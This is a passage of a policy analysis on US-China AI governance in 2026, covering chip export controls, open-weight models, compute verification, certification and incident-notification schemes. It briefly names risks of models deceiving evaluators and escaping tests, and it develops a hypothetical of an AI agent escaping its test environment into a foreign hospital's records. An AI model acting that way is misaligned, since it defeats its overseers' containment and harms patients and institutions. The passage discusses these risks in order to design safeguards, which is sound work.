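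Trump objects for another reason. He said after the September summit that China wanted "to stop our progress", and that the United States led by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent supports the dialogue, but he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks.

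Trump's refusal rules out sharing technology but not warnings, and he approved the incident channel at the same summit. But a useful warning may reveal something about the technology, because it may have to explain which system failed and how. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman found a more severe version of this problem in arms inspections.

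The American lead in AI has mixed effects on the prospects for a larger agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thinks Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that cooperation is complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still saw some value in dialogue for building confidence and helping each side understand the risks.

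Truss's doubt about compliance could equally apply to the United States, which signed at Bletchley, refused in Paris and signed again in New Delhi within two and a half years. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the regional summit there the same week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

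## What could carry over to frontier AI

The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding do not require either rival to give up anything it wants. An agreement that did would need some way to make both sides comply. The older regimes had several ways to do this, but each worked only under certain conditions, and AI chips meet more of those conditions than AI models do.

### What chip sellers can withhold

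Export restraint works when a few sellers control something buyers cannot make for themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need.

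All five companies are American or based in places friendly to the United States, and China is the customer Washington most wants to refuse. Chip controls therefore resemble COCOM, which targeted the rival power, and are a poor basis for a group that both rivals would join.

American policy loosened and then tightened in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began judging each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong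 Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, because China restricts imports to promote its own processors.

Chinese companies could not freely buy the best chips but could rent them in other countries, until a rule that took effect on 19 November closed that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. TechCrunch estimates that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, because Washington fears that they will pass chips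 on.

That same week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, also reports that Beijing is ready to answer new restrictions with its own. Both governments are using chips as leverage, so it is hard to see a norm in either's conduct. The Nuclear Suppliers Group at least tells buyers what they must do to qualify. The November rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, so a Chinese developer would not escape it by testing its models more carefully.

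### Weights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while many leading Chinese companies publish theirs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no laboratory can enforce safeguards once people have downloaded a model. In a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology.

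Published models trail the best private ones by months, though the number depends on the test. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, the research group Epoch AI's tracker, *Open-weight models*, put the lag at six to seven months. Raschka (2026) measured how long published models took to match private models' earlier scores on general benchmarks (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). By that measure, on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. None of these figures covers stronger models that companies have not released.

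The gap may soon widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that curbs on rented chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. Chip controls cannot stop this, because the developer mainly needs access to the stronger model. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and developers now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

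The November rule removed the American export classification for model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that the government never enforced.

A supplier group that included both rivals could not keep chips from China, but it might keep dangerous model weights from criminals and terrorists, whom both governments have reason to fear. Epoch AI found that another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. The two governments could agree to stop their companies from publishing any model that exceeded an agreed danger level in hacking or biology.

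The group would mostly gain time. Six months would be useful if software makers used them to repair flaws with the help of private models. But a single publisher outside the group could end the delay for everyone. On the day of release, q in the earlier formula for export restraint (the share of refused orders that outsiders can fill) would jump from near zero to near one.

Such an agreement would also hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because publishing weights is a larger part of their business. Beijing would probably ask for chips in return, but the negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks.

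Some Americans want to increase their country's lead in AI before accepting any limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and should therefore make that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is large enough, widening it through tighter controls will not make an agreement more likely.

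### Checking a training run

Outside inspectors need something they can count without learning much else. Most proposals for AI would have them count chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, and engineers can measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An agreement could limit the FLOP in any one training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and split the job into watching declared data centres, tracking new chips from the factory and finding hidden sites. They think the first is technically feasible because inspectors could shut down a declared site in the worst case, and the second because only a few factories make the chips. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls.

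A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is usually recognisable in satellite images. One automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. Researchers have proposed limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach them if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

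| Hidden site | Appearance from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 chips | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 chips | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | About 800 years |

The strictest limit is the hardest to enforce, since a site that looks like a hospital could break it within a month. The loosest would be much harder for small hidden sites to break, but it would permit training runs about 50 times the size of GPT-4's. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so any limit would have to fall over time.

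A determined state might hide a larger site or link several small ones. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that they could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

At a declared site, inspectors could repeat parts of the training. The developer would save records at intervals, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches and compare the results. If the developer had falsified a share f of the stretches and inspectors checked n of them, their chance of finding at least one false record would be

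1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the reported results were falsified, checking 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. But inspectors would need the code and data to repeat the work, and a rival would want those more than almost anything else a developer has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit all their training code so that inspectors can look for forbidden methods. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, either rival might gain more by exploiting such access than by keeping the agreement.

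*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less revealing method, which would record fingerprints (short codes computed from data) of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. It would not rely on a processor that both sides had to trust. The fingerprints would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but inspectors would still need other methods to show that the use was lawful.

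Most of these methods are less ready than the proposals might suggest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary data-centre inspections as feasible now, but not yet the most demanding audits, which would test chips destructively and look for active deception. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips that cannot exceed a set amount of training, but concede that such hardware is not ready. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other.

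Governments could practise verification on export controls first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests inspecting data centres by video and asking buyers at short notice to send back particular chips. A buyer that had secretly resold those chips could not return them. Inspectors would learn something from these checks, but China has little reason to help perfect a system designed to deny it chips.

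### Certifying governments

Aviation standards have force because governments can refuse aircraft from countries with poor regulators. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). States would create an International AI Organization, modelled partly on ICAO, to certify national jurisdictions rather than individual companies, based on whether each government held its developers to agreed standards. Members would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal does not cover military AI.

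An international organisation that certified governments rather than companies could suit rivals, because foreign inspectors could study how a regulator works without reading a company's code. That would also make the check weaker, since a government that wants its companies to win may overlook their faults. The organisation would therefore need compulsory audits like ICAO's.

Nobody has created the organisation. Belfield proposed a related pair of institutions in 2024. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only states with certified rules import advanced chips. A government could then earn access to chips by getting its rules certified, an option the American controls do not give China. But the plan would work only if the chip-making countries put safety ahead of denying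 chips to China.

The national rules that either body would certify still differ widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty regulate the same subjects but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define which general-purpose models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea do so with a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The others rely on written descriptions or the type of content a model produces. A certifying body would first have to get governments to agree on which models to cover.

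Refusing a model is also harder than refusing an aircraft, because an aircraft has to land at an airport, while a model can be downloaded or built into another product. An import ban on everything made with AI could soon stop much ordinary trade. Governments could more easily bar uncertified models from cloud services, hospitals and their own departments. This would not stop private use, but it would affect many paying customers.

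The pressure would have to come mainly from countries where both American and Chinese companies want to sell, since neither group depends much on the other's home market. Washington is already prepared to use trade this way to enforce its chip controls. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The American government could enforce a safety standard the same way if it wanted one.

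### An AI agent in a foreign hospital

Incident notification works when governments fear the same accidents and hear promptly about accidents at home. American and Chinese fears have become more similar. In an interview with The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao notes that China's latest safety framework names the risks of models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves. American AI executives have raised similar concerns. But the framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public.

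Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and it escapes its test environment and gets into the patient records of a hospital in China. The hospital would probably notice first, but it would see only an intruder using rented servers. The company could identify the agent from its own logs if somebody thought to check them. Until the hospital and the company compared what they knew, Chinese investigators might reasonably suspect American spies.

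A rule for AI could leave the reporting state less discretion than the 1986 nuclear convention does, by listing protected systems such as hospitals, power grids and banks. The state would have to give a warning whenever an AI agent entered one of these systems abroad without authorisation, even if nobody was hurt. Companies would have to report to their own government on the same terms. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An intrusion that harmed nobody might not qualify under that law, and 15 days would be far too long for a hospital whose systems an agent had entered.

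Within hours, the company would tell the US government, which would tell the Chinese government. The warning would identify the hospital, the time of entry and the internet addresses the agent used. It would also state what the agent had copied or changed, whether it was still running and how to block it. A report on the cause could follow. The model's weights and the company's training methods could stay secret.

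The software flaw that let the agent in would be harder to handle. The hospital would need to know about it to keep other intruders out, but American hospitals might use the same software, and Chinese intelligence could exploit the flaw against them before they repaired it. Washington could give the details to the software's maker and send Beijing only protective steps until a repair was ready.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the warning. If Washington listed the agent's actions before seeing the hospital's records, and the list matched the records, that would be good evidence that the agent belonged to the company, but it would not prove that nobody had sent it there on purpose.

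The procedure would fail if someone in a third country had downloaded the model and was running it privately. The developer would have no logs to check, and the two governments might not know whom to ask. Zhao sees a similar weakness in Chinese regulation, which depends on finding a service provider to hold responsible. A notification agreement is therefore better suited to accidents inside large companies, where the OpenAI break-ins began.

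Peer review would be riskier for those companies. Reactor operators in different countries rarely compete for the same customers, so a visiting engineer learns little that could hurt the host's business. AI companies compete worldwide, and a visitor might learn how to build a better model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Jeffrey Ding's finding from nuclear history that cooperation on more complex safety technology requires more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

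Reviewers from rival countries might begin by examining how companies confine AI agents during tests and shut them down. More cautiously, each country could appoint its own evaluators, who could compare methods with evaluators abroad without entering foreign laboratories. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators ongoing access to training inside AI companies. According to Zhao, Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but Chinese rules give independent evaluators no such role.

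### Two classes of state

A treaty with two classes of member needs a stable line between them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty distinguished its members by whether they had already set off a nuclear explosion, which is hard to hide. No comparable event shows that a state has a frontier model. If a treaty reserved the AI capabilities of December 2026 for the states that already had them, published models would probably match those capabilities within a year, and the excluded states could download them.

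Most states without frontier models could not afford to train one soon, so they would give up little at first by promising not to. They might make that promise in return for chips, access to the best models and help using them. Hatz describes one such proposal, "NPT+", which combines a limited spread of advanced AI with rules on its use and shared benefits. But published models make such an offer less valuable, and many governments would remember how slowly the nuclear powers acted on their promise to disarm.

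The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a Chinese-convened group that included foreign experts, criticises export controls and "technological blockades". It calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and equal opportunity for all countries to develop AI. This position helps China win support from poorer states, although almost any treaty that divided states into two classes would place China in the upper one.

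A treaty could instead forbid all states from training a model above a certain size without inspection. Formally this would bind all members equally, as the 1963 test ban did, but it would mainly restrain the United States and China. States without frontier models might well prefer this. The two rivals would find it harder to accept, especially whichever was ahead.

A freeze that preserved the American lead would put China in much the same position as Japan under the naval ratio. Hatz cites Boudreaux's account of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous atomic work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained by stopping the spread of the bomb. He thinks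 a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

### The case against nuclear comparisons

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and described the objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms that require rare materials, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is largely software that people can copy at almost no cost. Governments built the first bombs, but private companies lead in AI. AI also changes faster than international bodies can respond. Governments disagree about how dangerous it is, and no event has settled the question as Hiroshima did for the atomic bomb. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, even though its inspectors work with measurable materials.

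Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, because failed policies are a warning and old proposals widen the range of ideas. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it is not evidence that any nuclear institution would work for AI.

The usual answer to copying is to control chips. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that verifying AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms if governments focused on hardware and prepared early. His argument is convincing for training but much less so for what happens afterward, because a finished model can be copied without another training run, whereas every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

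Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle. Chemical companies admit international inspectors, and reactor operators formed WANO themselves. Belfield argued in 2024 that rules on frontier training could focus on the 5 to 10 largest companies, but accepted that this argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made frontier models cheaper to build.

The lack of agreement on the danger of frontier AI is a serious problem, but even the shared shock of Hiroshima did not bring quick results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years later.

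The critics' strongest argument is about speed. A treaty could let a technical committee revise its limits, and Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already update the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. But each rival would want a veto over such a committee, as France did over the nuclear suppliers. The rivals could agree to lower the limit every year unless both chose to keep it, so that a veto could not stop it from tightening. A government that disliked the next reduction could still withdraw from the treaty.
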